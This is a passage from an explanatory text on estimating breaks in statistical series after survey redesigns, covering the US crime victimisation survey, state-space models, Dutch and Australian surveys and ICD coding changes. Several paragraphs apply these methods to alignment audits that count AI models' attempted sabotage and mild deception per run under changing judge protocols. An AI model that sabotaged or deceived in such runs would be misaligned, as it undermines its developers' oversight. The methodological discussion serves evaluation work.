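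This pattern fits the designers' explanation. Most people would recognise a mugging as a crime and remember it without much prompting, whereas a shove from a neighbour might not come to mind or seem worth mentioning. More prompting could also bring in incidents that don't qualify, so higher counts don't prove greater accuracy. But the increases came mainly where earlier research had found people leaving incidents out, which makes better recall the more likely explanation.

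### Differences by offender and victim

The effect on violent crime also depended on who the offender was, whether the victim had called the police, and who the victim was.

| Violent crime | New divided by old | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Offender a stranger | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| Offender not a stranger | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| Reported to police | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| Not reported to police | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| Victim white | 1.6 | 0.10 |
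| Victim black | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Victim aged 18 to 24 | 1.3 | 0.11 |
| Victim aged 35 to 44 | 1.8 | 0.21 |
| Victim aged 65 or over | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Household income under $15,000 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| Household income $15,000 to $34,999 | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| Urban | 1.4 | 0.11 |
| Suburban | 1.7 | 0.14 |

These differences change other statistics from the survey. Victims had reported about 50% of violent crimes to the police under the old method but about 43% under the new one, because nobody had reported most of the additional incidents. Someone who compared the two figures without knowing about the redesign might have concluded that victims were losing confidence in the police.

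Kindermann and colleagues found that the new method generally raised the counts most for groups with traditionally low rates of victimisation, such as white people and those on higher incomes. Burglary was an exception, with a larger increase for black households than for white ones. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single difference, because some differences would appear by chance. The report divides victims by age, race, income, sex and locality, which gives 28 pairs of groups to compare for each type of crime. Even if the redesign had affected every group equally, about three of them would differ significantly at the 90% level.

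Some of the variation could come from the mix of crimes that each group experiences. Kindermann and colleagues suggest that the increase may have been smaller for young black people because more of the violence against them is robbery or other unambiguous crimes. The figures for separate crimes partly support this. The ratio for simple assault was similar for white victims (1.9) and black victims (1.7), and the ratio for robbery was 1.0 for both. But the ratio for aggravated assault was 1.3 for white victims and 0.8 for black victims, a significant difference, so the mix of these broad categories of crime cannot explain all of the variation.

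The redesign had much less effect on research into who becomes a victim. Statistical models of victimisation gave much the same results with data from either method, except that age and income had weaker effects on simple assault under the new method. A change of method can therefore shift the level of a series considerably without changing most of the relationships in the data.

### Why one overall factor fails

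Suppose an analyst wants to convert an old violent crime rate into its equivalent under the new method. Multiplying it by 1.49 works for the country as a whole in 1992, because 1.49 is an average of the factors for the separate crimes, weighted by how common each crime was under the old method:

overall factor = sum over crimes of (share of the old total × factor for that crime)

A population with a different mix of crimes needs a different overall factor, even if the redesign affects each type of crime the same way everywhere. The table shows this for two imaginary towns with only two types of violent crime. Under the old method, both towns have 30 violent crimes per 1,000 people.

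| Per 1,000 people | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies, old method | 5 | 20 |
| Simple assaults, old method | 25 | 10 |
| Total, old method | 30 | 30 |
| Robberies × 1.03 | 5.15 | 20.60 |
| Simple assaults × 1.75 | 43.75 | 17.50 |
| Total, new method | 48.90 | 38.10 |
| Overall factor | 1.63 | 1.27 |

An analyst who pooled the two towns would get a factor of 1.45 and convert both totals to 43.5. This is 11% too low for Town A and 14% too high for Town B. It also makes the towns look equally violent, although the new method would put Town A's rate 28% above Town B's.

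The same error can distort a trend. Suppose the two columns describe one town at two dates, first with B's mix of crimes and later with A's. With a factor of 1.45 for every year, the adjusted series is flat, but with a separate factor for each crime it rises by 28%. This matters for the US series, which covers two decades under the old method. BJS has published long-run trends that adjust the rates from before the redesign to the level of the new method. Any adjustment based on the 1992 split assumes that the new questions would have had the same effect in 1973, when attitudes to violence in the home, for instance, may have been different. The annual report *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) avoids this problem by starting its trend in 1993 and using only data collected since the redesign, so that comparisons over time are reliable.

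Using a separate factor for each crime helps, but the method's effect can also vary among victims of the same crime. The ratio for simple assault was 2.7 for victims aged 35 to 44 and 1.0 for those aged 65 or over. An analyst could calculate factors for each crime within each age group, but the estimates soon become too noisy to use. The most extreme case in the 1992 results is household theft where the head of the household was aged 12 to 17, with a ratio of 3.9 and a standard error of 4.78. A sensible compromise is to separate the categories where the method clearly has different effects and pool the rest.

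An alignment audit can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the two towns are two AI models, robbery is attempted sabotage, simple assault is mild deception, and the rates are per 1,000 runs. A new judge with clearer instructions on deception might raise the count of mild deception by 75% and hardly change the count of sabotage. If the developer measured the break only on model A, it would get an overall factor of 1.63. Applying that factor to model B's old result of 3.0% of runs gives 4.9%, but the new protocol would find unwanted behaviour in only 3.8%. The developer would overstate model B's equivalent rate by more than a quarter, and if B were the older model, its successor would look better than it should. Reporting separate factors for sabotage and deception would avoid the error in this example.

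### The 2024 split

The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) began a second redesign because crime and people's willingness to take part in surveys had changed since 1992. According to its *Update on the NCVS Instrument Redesign*, the new questionnaire keeps the two stages of screening and classification but has updated screening questions. It also collects more detail about incidents and the help victims looked for, and adds questions about police performance and community safety.

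The research company Westat had already compared the old and new questionnaires in a national field test from October 2019 to March 2020. But Westat used its own interviewers, so the results might not have held for the Census Bureau's staff. In 2023 BJS planned a pilot with the Census Bureau, covering about 3,500 homes, to find problems with the software, training and fieldwork. The pilot sample did not represent the country and was not designed to measure differences between the questionnaires, and BJS decided in advance not to publish any estimates from it. *Update on the NCVS Instrument Redesign* (Truman and Brotsos, 2023) describes these plans and the design of the 2024 split.

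By then the survey was much larger, with about 240,000 people in 150,000 households in a typical year. The Census Bureau first selects areas (large metropolitan areas, counties or groups of counties) and then addresses within them. For 2024 it split the addresses within each area at random, with about half receiving each questionnaire. Crime rates vary a lot from place to place, so assigning whole areas to one questionnaire or the other would have mixed these differences with the effect of the questionnaire. Splitting within areas largely removes them from the comparison.

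Interviewers used both questionnaires. The Census Bureau usually gives a case to the interviewer who lives nearest, and it can reassign the case during the month if nobody has answered the door. Restricting each interviewer to one questionnaire would have required more staff or a reorganisation of the regional offices, and it would have disrupted interviewers' relationships with households they visit repeatedly. Because the same interviewers used both questionnaires, neither had a more experienced team or a lighter workload, so the design largely avoids a parallel survey effect.

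### Contamination between methods

Sharing interviewers creates another risk, which Truman and Brotsos call contamination. An interviewer who has learned the new questionnaire may start to ask the old questions differently, perhaps by pausing longer or adding a prompt from the new version. The labour force agencies avoided this by using separate staff.

Before the split, every interviewer was to receive training on the new questionnaire, with instructions to keep using the old one exactly as before. That training could itself change the old questionnaire's estimates. Earlier research had shown that training can change survey estimates, and the Census Bureau did not normally give experienced interviewers refresher training on the crime survey. BJS and the Census Bureau planned to watch for this contamination by tracking paradata, which are records of the interview process such as how long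 each part takes.

Contamination would affect two comparisons at once. Let *m* be the true break effect and *c* the amount by which the new training raises the results from the old questionnaire. Leaving out sampling error,

old questionnaire, change from 2023 to 2024 = real change + *c*

new minus old questionnaire in 2024 = *m* − *c*

The two *c*'s cancel when an analyst adds the equations, so the total change from the old questionnaire in 2023 to the new one in 2024 is correct. But part of the break would appear as a rise in crime. If the new questions really added 5 crimes per 1,000 people and contamination added 1 to the old results, BJS would estimate a break of 4 and overstate the real change in crime by 1. BJS cannot detect this error from the split alone, because the split includes no interviewers who know only the old questionnaire throughout the year.

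Interviewers hired during 2024 offer a partial check, because the plan was to train them on the old questionnaire first. Analysts could compare how many incidents these interviewers recorded with the old questionnaire before and after their second round of training. The comparison would be imperfect because new interviewers typically record more incidents than experienced ones, so their counts may fall anyway as they gain experience.

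In an automated audit, the auditor model normally starts each run afresh, so it cannot carry habits from one protocol to the other, but the people who maintain the protocols can. After seeing the results of the new scenarios, an engineer might fix a weak scenario in the old set or edit a scoring instruction that both protocols share. To prevent this, the developer can save a fixed copy of the old protocol, including its models and software, before anyone starts work on the new one.

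### Why BJS did not enlarge the sample

Halving the sample makes each set of estimates less precise. According to Truman and Brotsos, BJS considered adding households temporarily to make up for this but decided against it, partly because many of them would have been at their first interview. People at that stage tend to include incidents that happened before the six-month period, which survey researchers call telescoping. BJS adjusts its weights to compensate, but it expected that a sudden increase in first interviews could still inflate the crime rate. The Census Bureau would also have needed more interviewers, and their inexperience could have raised the counts further. BJS also considered the cost.

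A larger sample would have complicated the comparison with 2023, when the survey had its usual mix of households and interviewers. BJS already tells readers not to compare its 2006 estimates with those for other years because of changes to the survey. The comparison between the two questionnaires would not necessarily have been biased, because the extra households and staff could have been spread evenly across both halves. A developer with a stored model can run all the old scenarios and all the new ones if it has the resources, since extra runs with the new protocol do not alter the results from the old one.

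BJS suspended all the survey's supplements in 2023 and 2024, including those on identity theft, fraud and contact with the police, to concentrate on the new questionnaire.

### The loss of precision in 2024

The half of the sample given the old questionnaire produced interviews with 109,341 people in 69,396 households. A typical year has 240,000 people, so standard errors would be nearly 50% larger, other things being equal. Tapp and Coen found a violent crime rate of 23.3 per 1,000 people, not statistically different from 22.5 in 2023.

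The loss of precision is easier to see in the smaller groups. The violent crime rate for people aged 12 to 17 rose 37%, from 21.4 to 29.3 per 1,000, but the increase was not statistically significant. The rate for people who were American Indian, Alaska Native or of more than one race rose from 50.4 to 90.2, and this increase was not significant either. In an ordinary year, the survey might have been precise enough to show whether changes of this size were real.

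In police figures collected by the FBI, violent crime other than homicide fell by about 5% between 2023 and 2024. The survey could not confirm this fall or rule it out. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, notes that the rate of serious violent crime in the survey did not change significantly, but that the survey's small sample and low response rate make it hard to draw conclusions about the trend.

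### Linking 2023 to 2025

BJS designed the split so that users would not have to compare an old result from one year with a new result from another. The plan had three comparisons:

- The old questionnaire in 2023 and 2024 shows how crime changed between those years.
- The old and new questionnaires in 2024 show the break effect.
- The new questionnaire in 2024 and 2025 shows how crime changed after that.

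An analyst who wants the change from 2023 to 2025 can multiply the first and third changes and leave out the break. The necessary figures became available in October 2026, when the Bureau of Justice Statistics published *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, which puts the violent crime rate for 2025 at 25.7 per 1,000 people. *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows*, a news report republished by The Good Men Project, gives the new questionnaire's 2024 rates as 9.9 for serious violent crime and 18.8 for simple assault, which add up to 28.7.

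| Comparison | Violent crimes per 1,000 people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Old questionnaire, 2023 to 2024 | 22.5 to 23.3 | 1.04 |
| Old to new questionnaire, within 2024 | 23.3 to 28.7 | 1.23 |
| New questionnaire, 2024 to 2025 | 28.7 to 25.7 | 0.90 |

Multiplying the first and third ratios, which excludes the effect of the redesign, gives a fall in violent crime of about 7% between 2023 and 2025. Comparing the 2023 figure of 22.5 directly with the 2025 figure of 25.7 includes that effect and suggests a rise of 14%.

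The 7% is only a rough estimate, because both of its links use a half sample. If a full sample has a sampling variance of *v*, a half sample has about 2*v*. Adding the variances for the old questionnaire in 2023 and 2024 and the new one in 2024 and 2025 gives *v* + 2*v* + 2*v* + *v* = 6*v*. An unchanged survey would have needed only the first and last years, with a variance of 2*v*. The standard error of the linked change is therefore about 1.7 times as large (this ignores the overlap between one year's households and the next, and treats absolute and percentage changes alike). The 7% may well be consistent with no change. The 2025 sample was also smaller than usual. CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* reports completed interviews with 101,980 households, 53% of those eligible.

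### What the new questionnaire found

The 2024 results resemble those of 1992 in some ways. The new questionnaire raised the rate of simple assault from 14.4 to 18.8 per 1,000, a ratio of 1.31, but gave nearly the same rate of aggravated assault as the old one (4.5 against 4.7). The combined rate of rape, sexual assault and robbery rose from 4.2 to 5.4. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, also finds that the gap between the questionnaires was generally wider for crimes that victims often do not report to the police. The property crime rate rose from 97.6 to 138.0 per 1,000 households, but this comparison is misleading. The new total appears to include vandalism, which the old one did not, so part of the increase comes from a broader definition of property crime rather than better prompting.

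The rate of serious violent crime measured with the new questionnaire fell by 25% from 2024 to 2025, and the rate of aggravated assault fell by 31%. The FBI's figures also fell, but its figure for aggravated assault fell by only 7.2%. The two sources measure different things, and the survey classifies crimes by the year of the interview, so its 2024 figures include incidents from as early as July 2023. Sampling error could also account for a good part of the difference.

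Interviewers who had just learned the new questions may also have followed them more carefully in 2024 than in 2025. If so, the 2024 split would overstate the lasting break effect, and the later fall in crime would look too large. BJS had also planned to start adding new areas to the sample in 2025 to reflect the 2020 census. If it kept to that schedule, the comparison between 2024 and 2025 also includes a small change of sample. The reported fall may still be right, but one year of overlap gives analysts little data to test it with. Continuing the old questionnaire in a small part of the sample through 2025 would have provided a second estimate of the break.

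The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) has published a separate report on the new questionnaire's 2024 results, but as of December 2026, it does not seem to have issued an official adjustment for the older series. In its October release, BJS tells users that estimates from the new questionnaire are not comparable with the old ones. It plans to publish final 2025 figures in 2027.

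## Estimating a break without enough overlap

Agencies can't always afford an overlap like those of 1992, 1994 and 2024. In 1997 the US National Health Interview Survey switched to a radically different design without a parallel run, and its figures then seemed to show that fewer children had asthma. Researchers studying obesity among workers had to analyse the years before and after the change separately. *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities due to a survey redesign* (van den Brakel and Roels, 2010) gives both examples and estimates the break from the published series alone. This needs no extra interviews, but it relies on an assumption about how the series would have developed without the redesign.

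### The model step by step

The method treats each published figure as a sum of four parts:

*y*ₜ = *L*ₜ + *S*ₜ + *βδ*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the figure for period *t*, *L*ₜ is the trend, *S*ₜ is the seasonal pattern and *ε*ₜ is the error, which is mostly sampling error. The term *δ*ₜ equals 0 before the redesign and 1 from then on, and *β* is the estimated break effect, the height of the step at the redesign.

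The trend needs a rule of its own. Van den Brakel and Roels use

*L*ₜ = *L*ₜ₋₁ + *R*ₜ₋₁

*R*ₜ = *R*ₜ₋₁ + *η*ₜ

where *R* is the slope and *η* is a random change in the slope. If *η* is always zero, the trend is a straight line. The larger its variance, the more the trend can bend.

The estimation then works as follows:

1. The analyst starts with a guess of zero for *β* and gives it an enormous variance, which amounts to knowing nothing about the break.
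2. An algorithm called the Kalman filter goes through the series one period at a time. It predicts the next figure, compares the prediction with the published one, and corrects its estimates of the trend and seasonal pattern.
3. At the redesign, the switch turns on. Because the model has no information about *β*, it attributes the whole gap between the first new figure and its prediction to the step.
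4. Later figures show whether the gap persists, and the filter revises *β* accordingly.
5. A second pass goes back through the series, so that the estimate for each period also uses the figures that came after it.

The analyst chooses the variances of *η* and *ε* by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed series most probable.

Because of step 3, the first figure from the new method gives no information about real change. As van den Brakel and colleagues point out, a model with only one new figure treats it as an outlier. An agency therefore has to wait for at least one more figure and expect to revise its estimate of the break as others arrive.

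The model can also replace the step with a break that grows over time or differs between seasons. These versions need more data after the redesign, and their extra flexibility makes them more likely to count real changes as part of the break.

### A real jump looks the same

The estimate is right only if the quantity being measured didn't change abruptly when the survey was redesigned. Suppose the share of adults who cycle to work has been rising by one percentage point a year, and a statistical office changes its survey in year 5. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the old method has no bias and there is no sampling error.

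| Year | Method | Published figure, % | True share if the new method adds 4 points | True share if cycling really jumps by 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | old | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | old | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | old | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 5 | new | 28 | 24 | 28 |
| 6 | new | 29 | 25 | 29 |
| 7 | new | 30 | 26 | 30 |

The old trend predicts 24, 25 and 26 for the last three years. Every new figure is 4 points higher, so the model estimates a break of 4 and fits the series perfectly. That estimate is correct in the fourth column. In the last column, the government opened a network of cycle lanes in year 5 and the new method made no difference, but the model still estimates a break of 4. An analyst who subtracted it would remove the effect of the cycle lanes. More years of data would not help, because both explanations predict the same series.

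Harvey and Durbin first used this kind of model in 1986 to estimate how a seat belt law had affected road casualties in Britain. In their study, the step was the real effect they wanted to measure. The equations are the same whether a new law or a new questionnaire caused the step, so analysts need other evidence to decide which one did.

One source of such evidence is a related series that the redesign did not affect, like the employer survey and benefit claims that economists used to check the 1994 result. If bicycle sales also jumped in year 5, the rise in cycling was probably real. Analysts can add the related series to the model, but they must then assume that the relationship between the two series stays the same.

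A pilot too small to measure the break precisely can also help, because it may show which direction to expect. For example, the tablet pilot that Smith and colleagues describe pointed to higher recorded spending by travellers. If a time-series model had then estimated a negative break, one possible explanation would have been a real fall in visitors' spending at about the same time.

### A Dutch survey with no parallel run

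Van den Brakel and Roels applied the model to questions about social life and the environment. From 1997 to 2004, Dutch interviewers asked these questions in people's homes throughout the year, as part of a general survey of living conditions. The budget cuts that led to the break in the Dutch crime figures also ended this survey. In 2005, a separate telephone survey replaced it, with interviews only from September to November. Both surveys had roughly 4,000 to 5,000 respondents a year.

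The model can estimate only the combined effect of several changes that happened at once. Telephone interviews tend to go faster and may produce less careful answers. The new survey also missed people without a listed number, so it had too few young people and members of ethnic minorities, and this shortage explained a substantial part of the breaks. Some of the answers also varied with the season.

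There were just eight annual figures from before the change and three from after it. Because the data are annual, the model needs no seasonal term. The table shows the estimated breaks for two questions, first with data up to 2006 and then with 2007 added. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Question and answer | Break in percentage points, data to 2006 | Break in percentage points, data to 2007 |
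|---|---|---|
| Separates chemical waste: always | 4.29 (1.07) | 3.07 (1.44) |
| Often | −4.35 (1.07) | −4.01 (0.75) |
| Sometimes | −0.01 (1.07) | 0.07 (0.75) |
| Rarely | 1.50 (1.07) | 1.63 (0.75) |
| Never | −1.44 (1.07) | −0.76 (0.98) |
| Contact with neighbours: at least once a week | 5.02 (0.93) | 4.44 (0.93) |
| Once in two weeks | 0.46 (0.66) | −0.07 (0.56) |
| Less than once in two weeks | −3.92 (0.96) | −3.01 (0.95) |
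| Never | −1.56 (0.48) | −1.35 (0.56) |

The new survey seems to have moved people towards more sociable and environmentally responsible answers. This fits earlier research in which people gave more socially desirable answers by telephone than in person. Van den Brakel and Roels therefore trusted the old survey more and adjusted the new figures to its level.

The standard errors look small for so few data points. If the office had interviewed 4,500 people with each method in the same year, the estimated break in a share of around 70% would have had a standard error of about 1 point, ignoring the details of the sample design. The model achieves about the same standard error for weekly contact with neighbours without any extra interviews. But this standard error covers only random variation within the model, not the possibility that people's habits really changed in 2005.

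The results also depend on details of the model. The shares for each question must add up to 100%, so the breaks must add up to zero, and the model behind the table enforces this. Without that restriction, the estimate for "always" separating chemical waste is 1.91 with a standard error of 1.88, which is compatible with no break. Even in the preferred model, one extra year of data lowered the estimate for this answer by 1.2 points and increased its standard error, probably because the 2007 figure made the fitted trend more flexible.

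Van den Brakel and Roels tested the models on 10,000 simulated series with known breaks. For weekly contact with neighbours, the true break was 4.5 points and the preferred model's average estimate was 4.27. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 1.21, about 30% larger than the standard error in the table. The simulation may exaggerate this gap, because it adds sampling error to figures that already contain some, but with eleven data points, widening the intervals would be sensible.

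A smooth adjusted series does not show that the correction is right. The model assumes a smooth trend and removes the step that interrupts it, so the adjusted series would look smooth even if the jump had been real. *A time series approach to estimate discontinuities due to a survey redesign* (2009), an earlier version of the study, reports that most of the leaps disappear after the correction and that the adjusted series look more reasonable, but it adds that there is no hard evidence for this.

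Sometimes an agency has to estimate a break without enough overlap. A market research company had collected the data for the Dutch travel survey since 2004, and Statistics Netherlands ended the contract in 2009 after concerns about quality. The dispute ruled out a parallel run. The last two years of the old series, which matter most for estimating a step in 2010, were also much less reliable than the rest. According to van den Brakel and colleagues, Statistics Netherlands used a model that gave those years less weight and based its final estimates on data up to 2014.

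### Adding a small parallel run

An agency that can afford some overlap can combine it with the model. In step 1 above, the analyst started from a guess of zero with an enormous variance. With a parallel run, the analyst starts from the difference that the run found and its actual variance. The Kalman filter then improves this estimate as new figures arrive. If the two sources are independent, their precisions add up:

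1/*s*² = 1/*s*²(run) + 1/*s*²(series)

where *s* is the standard error of the combined estimate. The parallel run also makes the result less dependent on the assumption that nothing real changed at the same time, because it compares the two methods in the same months.

Statistics Netherlands estimated breaks without full overlap when it redesigned its Labour Force Survey in 2010. The redesign could cause a different break at each of a household's five interviews. Van den Brakel and Krieg report that the office ran the old and new methods in parallel from January to June 2010, each with a regular monthly sample, but only for first interviews. Mainly for budget reasons, it used a time-series model to estimate the breaks at the other four. It made sense to spend the money on first interviews because the office sets the level of its published figures by them, so a poor estimate for a later interview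 would do less damage.

The differences between the two methods fluctuated considerably from month to month during the overlap. Van den Brakel and Krieg compare several ways to use these differences. The most natural is to start from the parallel run's estimate of the break and its variance. The analyst can also treat the average difference over the six months as the exact break. This can make the published series smoother, but it ignores the uncertainty in that average.

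Van den Brakel and Krieg also tried adding the number of people registered at the employment office to the model, which reduced the standard error of the unemployment trend but hardly affected the estimated breaks. They left this series out because there were strong signs that factors other than the economic cycle influenced it. It might have been more useful if unemployment had really jumped at the changeover. They also found that the standard error of the trend rose each time the new design reached another round of interviews, because the model then had another break to estimate.

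Work on the Australian labour force survey gives a better idea of how much precision each source adds. *Using state space models as a statistical impact measurement of survey redesigns* (2019) uses that survey as a case study in designing a time-series experiment to measure the effects of a redesign. Van den Brakel and colleagues report that the initial aim was an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5% break in the number of unemployed people, or 19,500 people. With a test at the 5% level, this requires a standard error of at most 2.5/2.8, or about 0.9%.

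A parallel run alone could achieve this only if the office used both methods at full sample size for 18 months. Van den Brakel and colleagues therefore simulated 100 series to test how smaller runs would perform when combined with the model. The second column of the table shows how much interviewing each plan involves with the new method before the changeover, measured in months at full sample size.

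| Parallel run | Extra interviewing, in months of the regular sample | Standard error from the run alone | Months after the changeover until the standard error is 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no estimate | never (it levels off at about 1.2%) |
| 18 months, new method at 20% of the regular sample | 3.6 | 2.79% | 18 |
| 12 months, new method at 50% | 6 | 1.98% | 12 |
| 18 months, new method at 50% | 9 | 1.38% | 9 |
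| 18 months, new method at 100% | 18 | 0.9% | 0 |

Without a parallel run, the model never reaches the target. Its standard error is 1.2%, so it could reliably detect only breaks of about 3.4% or more. A run with a fifth of the full interviewing can reach the target, but it takes three years from the start of the run instead of a year and a half. The 12-month run at half size reaches the target after 24 months in total, three months sooner than the 18-month run at half size and with a third less interviewing.

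The smaller, cheaper runs give users only a rough estimate at the changeover, followed by revisions. Van den Brakel and colleagues expect revisions of about 5.8%, 4% and 2.7% over the first 12 months for the three smaller runs, from smallest to largest. Each revision is about twice the standard error of that run's initial estimate.

The results for the smallest run may be slightly too good. The formula above combines standard errors of 2.79% and 1.2% into one of 1.1%, which misses the target. The actual model estimates a separate break for each of eight series, one per monthly interview, so it may get more information from the parallel run than the formula suggests. An agency planning to rely on a run this small would still want to repeat the simulation with its own data.

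### Several changes at once in 2006

In 2006, BJS made three changes to the US crime survey with no planned comparison. It brought in a new sample based on the 2000 census, replaced paper questionnaires with laptops, and began including first interviews in its estimates, having previously used them only as a reference point for later ones. The violent crime rate was 33% higher in the areas that were new to the sample.

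Part of this could have been real, since nobody had chosen the new areas to match the old ones in crime. But the new areas also needed new interviewers, and every household there was at its first interview, both of which tend to raise the counts. Comparing new areas with old ones therefore mixes differences in place, staff and interview stage. If BJS had randomly assigned some experienced interviewers to the new areas, it could at least have estimated how much the staff contributed.

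A time-series model also could not have separated the effects of three changes that began almost together. It could only have estimated a single step for the year. A permanent step would have been wrong for some of the effects anyway, because they would change as new interviewers gained experience and households moved on to their second interview. The alternative is to include an adjustment that applies only to 2006. In an annual series, this adjustment accounts for the whole gap between the 2006 figure and the trend, so the figure no longer contributes to the estimated trend.

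BJS reached much the same result without a model by marking 2006 as not comparable with other years. The series is long enough to show the general trend without that year. Losing one point would matter much more in a series with only five or six.

### Why a few model generations are not enough

More data improves the estimate of a break only if the trend is smooth. Van den Brakel and Roels tested this by simulating series of 11, 22 and 44 years, with the redesign nearly three quarters of the way through each. The table shows the standard errors of three estimated breaks, on a logarithmic scale. The series for the first break had the most variable trend, and the series for the third had a straight-line trend.

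| Trend | 11 years | 22 years | 44 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most variable slope | 0.141 | 0.124 | 0.123 |
| Less variable slope | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Straight line | 0.104 | 0.070 | 0.049 |

If the trend is a straight line, having four times as many years of data halves the standard error, because even distant years help to locate the line. But when the trend varies, only figures close to the redesign are of much use for estimating the step, so extra decades barely help. It is also hard to estimate how variable the trend is from a short series. For the first series, the true standard deviation of the changes in slope was 0.048, and the estimate from 11 years of data had a standard error of 0.046.

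Alignment audits of successive models give a short, rough series. Suppose a developer has audited four generations with the old protocol and found unwanted behaviour in 12%, 7%, 9% and 4% of runs. It then changes the protocol, and the fifth generation scores 6%. The rate changed by −5, +2 and −5 points between the first four generations, an average of −2.7. If that trend had continued, the fifth generation would have scored 1.3% under the old protocol, so the estimated break is 4.7 points.

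The standard deviation of the three changes is about 4 points, so the standard error of the estimated break is about 4 × √(1 + 1/3), or 4.7 points, which is as large as the estimate itself. Even this standard error is optimistic, because three changes are too few to show reliably how much generations vary. Running each model a million times would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between models rather than sampling error.

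The assumption that nothing real changed at the same time as the method is also much harder to defend for an audit. The Dutch office had no particular reason to think that people started talking to their neighbours more in 2005, but a developer that introduces a new protocol with a new model knows that the model's training, and perhaps its architecture, has changed. In the equations, the variables for the new protocol and the new model switch on together, so no amount of later data from the same model and protocol can separate their effects.

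Time-series estimates could work better for a single deployed model that a developer audits every week without changing the model or the software around it. The real trend should be nearly flat, so a sudden step when the judge changes would be good evidence of a break. But rerunning a stored model takes less time and needs no assumption about the trend. The developer still has the old scores, so rerunning works even if the old protocol is gone, perhaps because a provider has withdrawn the judge. A developer would have to rely on the trend across generations only if the older models were gone too, and with so few points the estimate would be close to a guess.

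## Processing the same records under old and new rules

When a statistical office adopts a new classification of diseases or a new way to fill in missing answers, it can process its stored records under both the old and new rules. Both versions describe the same people at the same time, so any difference comes from the rules and not from a real change or an effect of running two surveys in parallel.

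### Coding the deaths of 1996 twice

The United States classified causes of death using the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) from 1979 to 1998, and the tenth from 1999. The tenth revision has about 8,000 categories, compared with about 5,000 in the ninth. It also changed some of the rules for choosing one underlying cause when a death certificate lists several conditions.

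On a US death certificate, the doctor lists the chain of events that led to death in one part and other contributing conditions in another. Suppose the doctor enters pneumonia in the first part and a stroke in the second. Under the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, the underlying cause would often have been pneumonia. Under the tenth revision, pneumonia counts as a direct consequence of many more conditions, including strokes, so the same certificate is recorded as a stroke death.

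To measure such shifts, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) recoded its 1996 death records, which it had already coded under the ninth revision, under the tenth. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) gives preliminary results for 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%. Software did most of the coding. It rejected more than 450,000 records, and staff had time to code only 13,703 of these by hand before publication.

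The study's main product is a comparability ratio for each cause of death:

comparability ratio = deaths from the cause under the new rules / deaths from the cause under the old rules

A ratio of 1.2 means the new rules assign 20% more deaths to the cause. Both counts must cover the same group of conditions. For instance, the old published tables had a category for accidents and adverse effects of medical care, while the new ones list accidents separately. Dividing one published total by the other would have combined the effect of the new rules with the effect of the new categories, so NCHS first regrouped the old codes to match the new tables.

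| Cause of death | Deaths, old rules | Deaths, new rules | Comparability ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 | 0.0018 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 | 0.0071 |
| Kidney disease (nephritis and related conditions) | 20,242 | 24,939 | 1.2320 | 0.0044 |
| Septicaemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 | 0.0042 |
| Stroke and related conditions | 129,640 | 137,264 | 1.0588 | 0.0008 |
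| Cancer | 461,544 | 464,688 | 1.0068 | 0.0002 |
| Heart disease | 624,405 | 615,564 | 0.9858 | 0.0002 |
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 0.9962 | 0.0005 |

The increase for Alzheimer's disease comes mostly from how the rules classify wording on death certificates. The old rules put certificates that mentioned "Alzheimer's-type dementia" in a separate category, presenile dementia, while the new rules count any mention of Alzheimer's as Alzheimer's disease. For the same deaths, this change moved the disease from outside the ten leading causes of death to eighth place.

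### Why the standard errors are so small

The ratio for cancer differs from 1 by less than 1%, but its standard error is only 0.0002. If NCHS had coded one set of deaths under the old rules and a separate set of the same size under the new ones, the standard error would have been about 0.002, ten times as large. Separate sets would have needed about a hundred times as many deaths to match the precision of coding the same deaths under both rules.

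The gain comes from the overlap between the two counts. Most cancer deaths are in both, so chance variation in how many people died of cancer cancels out. Only the deaths that change category add much uncertainty. For a ratio close to 1, the standard error is roughly

√(number of deaths that enter or leave the category) / number of deaths under the old rules

Double coding reduces the standard error less when many deaths change category between the old and new rules. For influenza and pneumonia, it makes the standard error a little less than half what separate samples would have given.

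The formula also helps estimate how many deaths changed category, which the ratio can't show because it measures only the net effect. Kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under both sets of rules, so its ratio is 1.0000. But its standard error is 0.0022, which implies that roughly 440 deaths changed category, half moving in and half moving out. The 299 infant deaths from anencephaly, a severe birth defect, also have a ratio of 1, but their standard error is zero, which means that none of them moved. Checking whether the new rules changed which people a figure counts therefore requires the number of moves in each direction as well as the ratio.

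These standard errors do not cover every source of error. Anderson and colleagues treated the 80% of deaths as a simple random sample, although the records the software had rejected were mostly unusual cases, such as maternal deaths and complications of surgery. They thought serious bias was unlikely for most causes and left out causes with fewer than half their deaths in the file. NCHS later coded nearly all the remaining records. Miniño and Anderson report in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* that only 21,290 (0.9%) of the 2,318,212 records in the final file lack a new code. NCHS had lost the original input for some of these. For others, the input predated a correction to the cause of death, so the new code would have described a different cause from the old one.

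### From a ratio to an adjusted death rate

Between 1998 and 1999, the published death rate from influenza and pneumonia fell from 34.6 to 23.5 per 100,000 people, after adjustment for age. This looks like a fall of 32% in one year. To put the 1998 rate on the new basis, Anderson and colleagues multiply it by the comparability ratio:

34.6 × 0.6982 = 24.2

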